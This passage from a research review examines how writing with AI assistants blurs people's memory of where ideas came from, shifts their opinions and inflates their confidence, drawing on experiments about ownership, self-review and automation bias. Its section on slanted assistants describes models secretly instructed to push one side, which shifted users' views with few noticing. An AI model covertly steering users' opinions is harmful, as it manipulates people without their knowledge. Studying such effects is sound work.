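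*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. After reflecting on the past year, 470 participants either wrote three personal goals or received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were better formulated, but people felt much less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 46.6 per cent of those given AI goals had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8 per cent of those who had written their own. Differences in ownership partly accounted for this gap, so the initial feeling may have lasting effects. But each participant had goals from only one source, which left little opportunity to confuse the AI's goals with their own.

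No published study appears to have followed the same people over time to measure both how much they feel each idea is theirs and how well they remember where it came from. Researchers could do this by having people write with a chatbot and rate how much each idea in the text feels like theirs, on the same day and again a week later. At the second session, participants would also say whether they or the chatbot had supplied each idea, and the researchers would check their answers against the chat log.

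If people came to feel more ownership of the AI ideas they wrongly claimed as their own, but not of those they still recognised as the AI's, this would support the conjecture that ownership grows as people forget. If the ideas that felt least like theirs on the first day were the ones they later correctly attributed to the AI, low ownership might protect against false claims. Ownership ratings might also barely change while false claims became common. Asking authors whether a text feels like theirs would then reveal little about whether they know where its ideas came from.

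Giving the first ratings could change what participants later remember. A person who has just considered whether an idea feels like hers has probably also thought about who suggested it, so she may remember the source better. To check for this, the researchers would need a second group who gave no ratings until the following week.

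## Taking the AI's opinions and knowledge for one's own

An AI can also change what a writer thinks about a subject, or how much she thinks she knows about it. Suppose the analyst had no firm view on empty homes when she opened the chat, and the chatbot kept bringing up taxes and fines. By the end, she believes that owners respond only to penalties. She might correctly identify the source of every sentence in her paper and still assume she had always held this view.

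She could have come to favour penalties in at least three ways. She may have forgotten that the case for them came from a chatbot, and so stopped treating it with the caution she gives a chatbot's claims. She may have found the arguments convincing while remembering that they came from the chatbot. Or she may have written two pages in favour of penalties and concluded from them that she must favour penalties. Only the first requires her to forget a source, but in all three cases she can mistake the view for one she reached independently.

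### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people in the United States reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the underlying model, GPT-3, argue for social media with half of these participants and against it with the other half. All participants then took an opinion survey, and 500 other people judged which side each sentence the participants had written supported.

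Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38 per cent of their sentences and good in 28 per cent. Those who wrote with the favourable or the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. Some of them were probably just saving effort, since the posts people finished fastest leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences were also affected, and on average participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

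Participants' opinions shifted too, though less than their posts. In the survey, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in each direction, while posts shifted by about half a standard deviation.

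Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose view the assistant agreed with, 10 per cent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view it disagreed with. Most people in both groups did not think it had inspired or changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have made people stick to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before writing. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar on average, but the assistant shifted these answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some participants therefore seem to have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. The effect is small, and the researchers mention it only as a flaw in their measure, but it is the experiment's most direct sign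 that people mistook a new view for one they already held.

### Lists, warnings and earlier opinions

The researchers repeated the experiment with another topic and again found that the assistant swayed people (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026).

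In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information cannot fully explain the shift. Persuasion could still explain all of it, because an argument that appears just when a writer needs one may get more attention than the same argument in a list.

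About 30 per cent of the people who received suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well. Their essays contained no AI text, but they could have inferred their opinions from the sentences they typed themselves. Bhat and colleagues found that people can take up an assistant's topics even in sentences they write themselves.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while those without one did not. This makes it much harder to argue that the groups differed from the start.

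In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American for *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

This result counts against explaining the shift by forgetting alone, because a person who has just read that her assistant was biased still remembers using it. She may still be confused about the source of particular arguments, since a general warning does not identify which points in her essay came from the AI. Both experiments measured only short-term effects, so they do not show whether the new opinions last.

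### Why the opinions moved

The interviews in *Reactive Writers* show how an AI can persuade writers to change their position while they know that it is doing so. Bhat and colleagues found that the writers often stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and instead asked whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about its benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another could see in the replay that their essay had drifted from their neutral starting point, but was fine with that because they could always have taken it back. A third said that a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more".

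Writers may also have persuaded themselves when they tied suggestions to their own experience. One writer accepted two general sentences about how social media connects people, then felt a need to explain why they had said it, so they wrote about their own life. Bhat and colleagues connect this with research on self-persuasion, in which arguments people develop themselves influence them more than arguments they receive. They add that their study does not strictly establish a cause.

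Jakesch and colleagues suggest that self-perception theory may also apply. On this theory, people without a settled attitude work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. A writer who sees a critical essay under her name may conclude that she is critical of its subject. Williams-Ceci mentions two other possibilities. People may adjust the opinion they report to match what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey.

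Dolan reports that the 2026 experiments were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms. A study could do so by adding a source test like the one Zindulka and colleagues used. Before the opinion survey, half of the participants would see their essay with marks on every argument the AI had raised first. If the marks made no difference, forgetting would be an unlikely cause. If the marks reduced the shift in opinion, the cause could be either forgetting or self-perception, since people may infer less about their own views from an essay once they see how much of it the AI prompted. Another group could therefore be told to write an equally one-sided essay without AI or a list of arguments. If their opinions moved just as far, writing the essay would be enough to explain the change.

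Measuring opinions again weeks later would also help distinguish between two explanations. If people discount the AI's arguments at first and then forget where they came from, the shift in opinion should grow over those weeks. If the arguments merely come to mind easily after writing, the shift should fade.

### Searching online and feeling knowledgeable

People can also misjudge how much they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked people to rate how well they could explain things such as why cloudy nights are warmer. People who had first searched the internet for explanations of unrelated things rated themselves higher than people who had not. Fisher describes the result of the paper's nine experiments as an illusion in which people count information from the internet as their own knowledge.

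According to the researchers' summary, quoted on the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect remained when they controlled for the time people spent, the content they read and their freedom to choose what to search for. It appeared even when a search turned up nothing, and general overconfidence did not explain it. People who had searched also expected more brain activity while they answered the unrelated questions, which suggests that they were rating what was in their heads rather than what they could look up.

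Forgetting the source of an answer cannot explain these ratings, because the participants had not looked up answers to the questions they were rating. They misjudged their own knowledge in general. *Too humble for words*, a philosophical paper, cites similar evidence that people think they can explain a natural phenomenon better if they hear that experts understand it, even though they have received no explanation themselves.

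Other researchers have since replicated the effect of searching. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. As with the writing suggestions, taking an active part had an effect beyond that of the information.

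Fisher and colleagues did not test how well people could explain anything, so the high ratings in their study may have been accurate. *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (Mattes and Pieschl, 2022) compared people's confidence in their written explanations with scores from independent raters. Its 166 participants answered some questions with the internet and some without, always in their own words. After writing, they overestimated their answers by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale with the internet and by 0.25 points without it. The difference is small, and it was statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. When participants used the internet, they also rated the answers they had written with its help, rather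 than what they could have explained without it.

The effect may vary from person to person. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (2025) reports that access to a search engine raised people's confidence in their own thinking and memory if that confidence started low, but not if it started high. Some of this pattern may arise because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second measurement and unusually high ones tend to fall.

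Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, came closest to testing source memory. One of his eight experiments compared people who used Google with people who used Wikipedia. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, participants later saw 70 questions, 50 of them familiar, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. The Google users identified the source less accurately and more often credited their own memory with something they had found online. Ward attributes this to how seamlessly people can now reach online information. The result shows source confusion, whereas inflated confidence alone could have other causes.

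### When the explanation comes from a chatbot

A chatbot could make people even more likely than a search engine does to mistake outside knowledge for their own, because it answers as quickly and they need not even open a web page. But it also replies like another person, which might remind them that the knowledge is not theirs. *Mind or Machine?* (Hamilton, Ward and Yao, 2025) tested the second possibility. Unlike a search engine, a conversational agent did not raise people's confidence in their own cognitive abilities, and a more humanlike agent may even have lowered it. If a sense of talking to someone is what protects people, an assistant that completes their sentences at the cursor should protect them less than a chat window does.

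Other researchers have found signs of overconfidence in people who used chatbots. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could answer four questions, wrote explanations and then rated them. One group got explanatory texts by asking a custom version of ChatGPT, another read the same texts directly, and a third had no material. The gap between prediction and later rating was largest in the ChatGPT group, whose own explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who read the texts directly. Since the texts were identical, getting them from a chatbot must have made the difference, perhaps by affecting how carefully the students read.

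*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found a similar mismatch in 85 people who completed two learning tasks. Those with an ordinary chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. The other versions of the chatbot made people do more of the thinking, for example by giving hints instead of complete answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also cites an experiment in which people kept the confidence they had picked up from an AI after the AI was gone.

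These findings conflict less than they seem. Hamilton and colleagues measured people's confidence in their minds in general, while the two chatbot studies asked how well people understood or could explain particular material. After a chat, someone can overestimate how well she understands vacancy taxes without becoming more confident in her memory. Neither chatbot study asked participants where their knowledge had come from, so they may have clearly remembered that it came from the chatbot and still thought they had understood its answer.

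### Losing an independent standard

An author who reviews a text compares it with what she already believes. If the AI has changed those beliefs to match the text, she will find fewer problems, even if she remembers which parts the AI wrote. The analyst who has come to favour penalties may reread her paper, recall that the chatbot proposed the tax, and find nothing wrong with a paper that never considers repair grants.

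Consistent with this account, participants were three times as likely to call the slanted assistant's suggestions unbalanced when it contradicted their own view as when it agreed with them. They seem to have judged balance by their own opinions, so someone whose opinion has moved towards the AI's should find its slant harder to notice. The comparison is not a clean test of this, because it relied on participants' memories of their opinions before the task, which the assistant had already influenced.

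People's standards can shift even when an AI's answers are clearly labelled. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They gave their own answer, saw an answer they knew came from an AI, and could then change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with a biased AI also made their own judgements more biased. Forgetting who had said what probably doesn't explain this, since every trial showed them the AI's answer separately from their own.

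The earlier sum for missed errors leaves this loss out. It compared an author who confuses sources with one who never does, and both of them may have adopted the AI's view. Let *r* be the chance that the analyst would catch an error if she reviewed the text with the beliefs she held before the chat. As before, *a* is her chance when she knows the idea is the AI's, *s* is her chance when she thinks it is hers, and *m* is the chance that she makes that mistake. Compared with a review based on her earlier beliefs, her chance of catching the error falls by

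(*r* − *a*) + *m* × (*a* − *s*).

If her memory is perfect, *m* is zero and only the first part remains. With an invented value of 0.6 for *r*, the earlier invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.3 for *s*, and 0.62 for *m*, the total is about 0.22, or 22 extra missed errors in every hundred. Ten of those would have nothing to do with forgetting.

None of these experiments measured *r* − *a*, because the researchers asked people to give their opinions rather than to find errors in a text. The difference could also be negative, since a chat may teach the analyst enough about vacancy taxes to make her a better reviewer than she was before.

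The loss should also depend on the kind of error. Her view of penalties has little bearing on whether a percentage is correct, and she could still notice that the city's register restarts the count when a home changes hands. Her view matters more for questions without a fixed answer, such as whether the paper gives enough space to the other side or whether its evidence justifies its conclusion.

For some of these questions, the analyst could use a standard that does not depend on her current opinion. Participants judged their own explanations more accurately when Mattes and Pieschl gave them the raters' scoring scheme. A council's written criteria for policy papers might help her in the same way if they required her to compare the tax with at least one alternative that imposes no penalty.

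A colleague's opinion could also provide an independent standard, but perhaps not if the colleague has been using the same chatbot. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy. Two people in the analyst's office could likewise agree that the paper is balanced because the same model has shifted their views in the same direction.

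## Whether people check their own work less strictly

When the analyst reviews her paper, forgetting that an idea came from the chatbot does harm only if she is less likely to catch an error in an idea she thinks is hers (probability *s*) than in one she knows is the AI's (probability *a*). Psychologists have studied related questions using arguments, estimates, biased decisions and typing errors. Whether people check their own work less strictly seems to depend on what they are checking.

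### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

People's own arguments usually differ in quality from the ones they hear, so a fair comparison has to present the same argument both as their own and as someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this with a *choice blindness* procedure, in which researchers tell people that they gave an answer they did not give, and many fail to notice.

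In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Immediately afterwards, they saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer and the answer and argument of "another participant", and they could change their answer. On the fourth problem, the reminder was false, and the answer and argument attributed to the other participant were really their own. Participants who had answered wrongly read that they had given the valid answer, and those who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one.

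Among those who did not notice the swap, 56 per cent rejected their own argument and kept the answer the researchers had attributed to them. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for valid ones. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar figures of 58 per cent overall, 69 per cent for wrong answers and 43 per cent for valid ones.

The second experiment also recorded how critical people were while writing. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer while writing. This table covers the people who later missed the swap.

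| Stage | Gave up a valid answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| While writing their own argument | 24% | 20% |
| When their argument seemed to be someone else's | 43% | 69% |

Writing an argument for their own answer did not help people tell whether it was right. When the same argument seemed to come from a stranger, they judged both right and wrong answers more harshly, but the change was much larger for wrong ones. Some people rejected valid arguments and so ended up with wrong answers, but the share of valid answers to the swapped problem still rose from 43 to 64 per cent.

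### The people who noticed, and the problem of agreement

Trouche and colleagues excluded from these results the participants who said they had noticed the swap (53 per cent in the first experiment and 46 per cent in the second). Participants who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice, so the results describe somewhat weaker reasoners than the full sample. Fewer people may have noticed than said so, because the researchers described the trick before asking about it. In the first experiment, only 32 per cent of those who said they had noticed could identify the swapped problem, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking one of the five at random.

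In the worst case, everyone excluded for noticing would otherwise have accepted their own argument. The rejection rate would then fall to 60 out of 234 people (26 per cent) in the first experiment and to 30 per cent in the second. The second figure is still about twice the 14 per cent of people in that experiment who changed their answer to this problem while writing.

A more serious difficulty is that the swap changed two things. It made the argument seem like someone else's, and it made people disagree with the conclusion, because they believed they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues point to research on *belief bias* showing that people examine an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, even if someone else made it. The analyst agrees with the tax whether or not she remembers the chat. If the leniency comes from agreement, she will be just as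 lenient with the chat log open, and *a* and *s* will be almost equal.

The swap also showed the valid answer to everyone who had been wrong. Some may have recognised it as correct without finding any flaw in their old argument. A second look at the problem cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the second experiment had already taken one while writing their arguments, and it had not improved their answers. Unlike these participants, someone checking a council paper is not shown the right answer alongside the wrong one.

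Some evidence suggests that the source of a conclusion can affect how closely people check it, even when they have no stake in it. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez, in which people judged whether conclusions, such as that some tennis players are married, followed from a survey of a fictional town. People spotted faulty inferences more often when a corrupt local politician had supposedly drawn them than when a respected member of the community had. With sound inferences, the source made no significant difference. Distrust seems to have made people more careful without making them reject everything. How much less strictly the analyst checks when she forgets the chatbot's contribution may therefore depend on how much she distrusts chatbots. If she trusts them as she would a respected colleague, remembering might not make her any stricter.

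### Holding on to an estimate

Reviewing a paper can also mean responding to someone who disagrees with it. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They attribute this *egocentric discounting* to people knowing the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's.

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people favour their own opinion because of their reasons for it or because they believe it is theirs. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each estimate beside another participant's and could revise it. For one or two of the countries, the researchers presented the participant's real estimate as the other person's and labelled a different number as the participant's own.

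The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from the estimate labelled as theirs towards the one labelled as advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − "own" estimate| / |advice − "own" estimate|

If someone reads that she said 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 65, she has moved 5 of a possible 20 years, which is a weight of 0.25. A person who splits the difference has a weight of 0.5. The table shows the average weights for people who did not notice the swap.

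| What the researchers labelled as the participant's own | Ordinary questions | Swapped questions |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Their estimate for another country | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, with both numbers lowered by a year | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The same, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The figures in the last column were all well below 0.5, so people leaned towards whichever number they believed was theirs. If they had favoured their real estimates as strongly on the swapped questions as on the ordinary ones, the figures would have been around 0.8. A number's real source may still have mattered a little, since in three of the four experiments people moved further towards the supposed advice on swapped questions than on ordinary ones. Trouche and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains much of this difference, because people tend to believe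 statements they have come across before.

These experiments are closer to the analyst's situation than the logic problems are, because people believed that a number was theirs when it was not. Some participants in an earlier forecasting study by Harvey and Harries, which Trouche and colleagues describe, made the same mistake. People combined forecasts from four advisers, and the researchers varied who had made one of the forecasts and whose name was on it. Participants gave someone else's forecast as much weight as their own when it was labeled as theirs. They gave the forecast less weight only when it was someone else's and labeled as such.

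By analogy, an analyst who believes the tax was her idea may hold on to it more firmly when a colleague doubts it. That would weaken a different part of the review from the one involved in the logic problems, because participants in these experiments chose between numbers given without reasons and did not have to look for a flaw. A colleague who explains how owners can restart the count on the city's register gives the analyst a reason, and Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which exchanging arguments made people discount advice less.

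The analyst may also have had little resistance to the chatbot's idea because she asked for options before she had any of her own. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, who found that people weigh others' opinions with little bias when they have not yet formed one themselves. An author who starts with a plan and then asks a chatbot to comment on it probably discounts the reply more, so she would lose more caution if she later mistook the reply for her own thought.

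An author who forgets where a suggestion came from also can't use what they know about the source's record to judge it. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form a view of an adviser's reliability, and their results suggest that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If a chatbot once gave the analyst an invented statistic, she may be wary of its later suggestions, but only when she recognises that they came from the chatbot.

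### Bias in one's own decisions and in an algorithm's

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) compared people with machines, rather than with other people as the experiments on arguments and estimates did. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw useful information, such as star ratings or the number of trips, and something that should not have mattered, such as a photograph or a host's name that suggested the host was Black or white.

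Participants then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how far a bias such as race, age or gender had influenced those ratings. They saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings. Carey Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the difference remained when the "algorithm's" ratings were the participant's own under a false label. The result therefore cannot be explained by an algorithm exaggerating the bias it learned. The difference also remained when participants could earn a cash bonus by matching the judgment of another person who had seen the same ratings.

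In the last experiment, the researchers showed all participants their own ratings, attributed either to the participant or to an algorithm, and let them make corrections. Participants were more likely to correct the ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, and their final ratings were less biased.

This is the closest existing test of premise 2. The work was identical whether the label named the person or a machine, and the researchers measured both whether people noticed the problem and whether they fixed it. Agreement is also less of a worry than in the logic problems, because participants did not have to believe they had reached a different conclusion.

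However, participants judged their own work as if it were a machine's, which is the reverse of the analyst mistaking a machine's idea for her own. This difference doesn't matter if leniency depends only on whose work people think it is, but it could matter if leniency also comes from the knowledge people gain by doing the work.

Morewedge's explanation gives some reason to think that it does. When people look for bias in their own decisions, they ask themselves whether they were thinking about race or age. They usually find that they weren't and conclude that the decision was fair. They can't observe the reasoning of another person or an algorithm, so they examine the decisions themselves, where a pattern of bias is harder to excuse. This difference is called the *bias blind spot*, and the participants most prone to it also showed the largest gap between the two labels.

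Suppose the rising tax falls hardest on people who have inherited a house they cannot afford to repair. An analyst who remembers that the tax came from a chatbot may look at who would pay it. If she thinks it was her idea, she may instead ask herself whether she meant to burden poor heirs, and be satisfied that she did not. She may reach this answer even though she did not design the tax and so has no real memory of what it was meant to do. Trouche and colleagues describe a choice blindness survey on moral questions in which people gave detailed reasons for positions opposite to the ones they had stated.

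Participants saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their own ratings as in other people's ratings, so they seem to have been lenient with themselves rather than especially harsh on machines. Self-misattribution changes an idea's label from "not mine" to "mine", and that was the difference that affected how much bias participants saw. The label affected judgments only about improper influences. Participants were as willing to say that star ratings had affected their own decisions as to say that they had affected the algorithm's. An author may therefore be no more lenient with her own paper than with someone else's when judging features that do not embarrass her.

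The researchers also told participants which bias to look for, but nobody will tell the analyst that heirs are the group to worry about. If she never thinks of them, the paper will pass her check no matter who she believes had the idea.

### Proofreading one's own essay

Many writers say they cannot see their own typing errors. Psychologists tested this in the 1990s by having students write an essay about student life for 30 minutes and then, 20 minutes later, look for errors such as "student like" for "student life". The students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other people.

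The researchers blamed the disadvantage on familiarity with the text, rather than on people checking their own work less strictly. In another experiment, they made the students wait two weeks before proofreading, and the results suggested that the disadvantage came from knowing the text extremely well, not from having written it. Moderate familiarity even helped, since students who had first studied an error-free copy of someone else's essay found more errors in it than students who had not.

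Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the disadvantage. A team that tracked proofreaders' eye movements found no difference in how well people proofread their own texts and other people's. In a second experiment, the team had people study their own text until they knew it very well, and found only a weak difference that could have been due to chance. Students who spent longer and looked at more of the words found more errors. People also caught misspellings more often than correctly spelled words that were wrong in context.

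*Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* reports on a simpler task. Thirty-six people each wrote an essay, then searched it and a stranger's essay for a particular letter. They missed the letter less often in their own essay.

Even a reliable disadvantage would be weak evidence about source confusion, because it comes from having composed the text, whatever the author believes about who wrote it. An author who pastes in an AI's paragraph and later thinks she wrote it should still be able to read it with fairly fresh eyes, because she never composed the sentences. An author who puts an AI's idea into her own words knows the sentences well and may read past a missing word, but she would do so even if she remembered that the idea was the AI's. Familiarity lowers *a* and *s* by the same amount, so it does not affect the difference between them.

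A writer's memory of composing a text could still matter indirectly if it makes her think she has already checked it. The proofreading experiments cannot test this because every participant's task was to find errors.

### Labels on AI-written text

Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, tested whether people's beliefs about who wrote an AI-generated text change how well they find errors in it. Readers looked for inconsistencies in AI-written explanatory passages. One group read that the author was human, another read that it was an AI, and a third had no information about the author.

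The label made no significant difference to *hit rate* (the share of inconsistencies that readers caught), *sensitivity* (how well they told faulty text from sound text) or *response bias* (how readily they called anything an error). Hit rate alone is not enough, because a suspicious reader can raise it by objecting to more of the text. In a second experiment, people who saw text at 100 words a minute had a higher hit rate than those who saw it at 600, but they were also readier to report errors, and their sensitivity was no better.

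This null result is evidence against the idea that people automatically read more critically when they know an AI wrote the text, though a small effect could have gone undetected. It is weaker evidence about the analyst, because no group believed they had written the passage themselves. The bias experiments suggest that this missing comparison matters. If people treat algorithms much as they treat other people and are lenient only with themselves, changing a label from "human" to "AI" should make little difference, but changing it to "you" might still make a large one.

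Labels do influence some judgments about text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment on literary style using passages by GPT-4 and exercises by the French writer Raymond Queneau. Attributing work to a human or to an AI shifted readers' choices by 13.7 percentage points. Readers also took longer to decide without labels, perhaps because a label gave them a quick basis for choosing. Labels have more room to influence a judgment of quality than a check for inconsistencies, because an inconsistency is either there or not, while a passage can seem better than another for many reasons. Deciding whether a policy paper is balanced or its evidence persuasive is more like judging quality.

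Writers may change little of a text even when they know an AI wrote it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers endorsed AI-written paragraphs that stated their views, although they objected to many of the distortions that AI introduces. They edited 23.1 per cent of the paragraphs. Warning them about these distortions, such as making political opinions seem more extreme, did not reliably raise that figure. Because these writers knew the source of the text, their behaviour is an example of accepting AI output too readily rather than of source confusion.

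The value of *a* also limits the harm that forgetting can do. Since *s* cannot fall below zero, the gap between *a* and *s* cannot exceed *a*. If an author would catch only 20 per cent of the errors in text she knows an AI wrote, source confusion can add at most about 12 missed errors in every hundred, even with an *m* of 0.62 (0.62 × 0.2). The 23.1 per cent is not an estimate of *a*, because an edit is not the same as a caught error, but it is a reason not to assume that *a* is high.

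### Why believing a text is one's own might increase care

People may be too easy on work they regard as theirs, but they may also care more about it. One respondent surveyed by Wei and colleagues did not know enough about a topic "to judge and evaluate the output", so would not have called it "mine". Another expected to be annoyed at having to patch some code later. In both cases, a low sense of ownership went with little ability or desire to check the work.

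The comments cannot show whether the lack of ownership or the inability to evaluate the text came first. A person who cannot evaluate a text may feel no ownership of it, and teaching her to feel ownership would not teach her the subject. But the comments point to reputation, which most of the experiments leave out. Nobody's reputation depended on a logic problem or an estimate of life expectancy in Brazil, whereas the analyst has to answer questions about a paper with her name on it.

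Two results suggest that care alone may not be enough. The cash bonus in the bias experiments did not remove people's leniency towards themselves, and the bias blind spot does not depend on laziness. A conscientious author can examine her intentions at length and still overlook what her proposal would do. In the eye-tracking study, people who spent longer proofreading caught more errors, so extra care should help more with errors that take patience to find, such as a wrong figure in a long table.

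### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have led people to believe that they wrote an AI's text and then counted the errors they caught in it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which fifty people compared pairs of written responses and explained their preferences. On some trials, the researchers presented the rejected response as the chosen one. But the swap concerned which text people preferred, and people can prefer a text without thinking they wrote it.

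A study of eyewitnesses suggests a way to create a more convincing false belief about who wrote a text than a label does. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people answered questions about an event they had witnessed, and the researchers altered some of the answers. Many participants accepted the altered answers as their own and justified them, and their memories of the event later changed to match. An experimenter could ask people to explain the thinking behind a paragraph an AI had written, and then to review the paragraph a few days later. By then, some would probably remember the thinking as their own.

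The text under review would need planted errors of several kinds, such as a typing error, a false figure, a gap in the argument and an unfair effect on some group. It would also need sound passages, so that researchers could tell better detection from mere suspicion. Participants should agree with its conclusion whichever label they see, which would avoid the difficulty with the logic problems. They should check the text before anyone asks them who wrote it, because the question might make them suspicious.

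People who see through the deception would be harder to deal with here than in the logic problems, because they are likely to be the more careful readers. If the researchers dropped them from the group meant to believe the text was theirs, the remaining readers would catch fewer errors even if the belief had no effect. Keeping everyone avoids this bias but dilutes the difference. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that people catch 50 per cent of errors in text they think is an AI's and 30 per cent in text they think is theirs. If half of the second group saw through the deception and checked the text as they would an AI's, that group's average would be 40 per cent.

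With one planted error per person, a study would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 40 per cent, according to the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Without the dilution, it would need about 90 in each group. A study of 50 or 100 people that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

### Which kinds of checking could weaken

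Until someone runs that experiment, the case for premise 2 is strongest for judgments about bias. People saw less bias in the same decisions when they thought the decisions were their own, and they corrected less. An author who mistakes an AI's proposal for her own could plausibly miss its unfair effects for the same reason. There is also fair evidence that she would give the proposal more weight against a colleague's opposing view, at least if the colleague gave no reasons.

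The evidence that people judge their own arguments less strictly is weaker, because agreement with the conclusion may explain most of the apparent leniency. If so, source confusion would matter mainly while an author is still undecided about an idea, when she might question an argument she knew came from a chatbot but accept one she thought was her own. There is little reason to expect that believing she wrote the text much affects whether she catches typing errors, wrong words or contradictions in it.

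The analyst's actual error belongs to none of these groups. Nothing in the paper contradicts itself, and no amount of rereading will reveal that the register restarts the count. To find the flaw, she has to think of the register and go and look at how it works. Her chance of catching such an error is roughly

chance that she looks × chance that she spots the error if she looks.

The experiments on authorship told people what to judge, so they mostly measured how well people spot a problem once they look. A false memory could do more damage to whether they look at all. Suppose the analyst would look into how the city counts empty years 80 per cent of the time if she remembered that the tax came from a chatbot, and 40 per cent of the time if she thought it was hers. Once she looked, she would spot the problem 60 per cent of the time in either case. Her chance of catching the error is then 0.48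 if she remembers the source (*a*) and 0.24 if she thinks the idea was hers (*s*). With an *m* of 0.62, she would miss about 15 more errors in every hundred, although her skill at spotting them had not changed.

These values are invented, and the difference could be reversed if the analyst prepares more thoroughly to defend her own ideas. But knowing that a chatbot suggested something is an ordinary reason to look it up. If she believes she worked out the tax herself from the city's worst cases, she may think she has already checked it.

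## Telling source confusion apart from over-trust in AI

If the analyst approves the rising tax without noticing the gap in the city's register, we can tell that her review was weak but not why. She may have mistaken the chatbot's idea for her own, or she may have remembered that it came from the chatbot and trusted the chatbot too much.

### Accepting an answer while knowing its source

Psychologists were studying over-trust in machines long before ChatGPT. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. Neither error requires a false memory. The analyst could make the first by accepting a tax that owners can avoid, and the second by never thinking of the register because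 the chatbot didn't mention it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe *cognitive surrender*, a broader habit of accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as arithmetic, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

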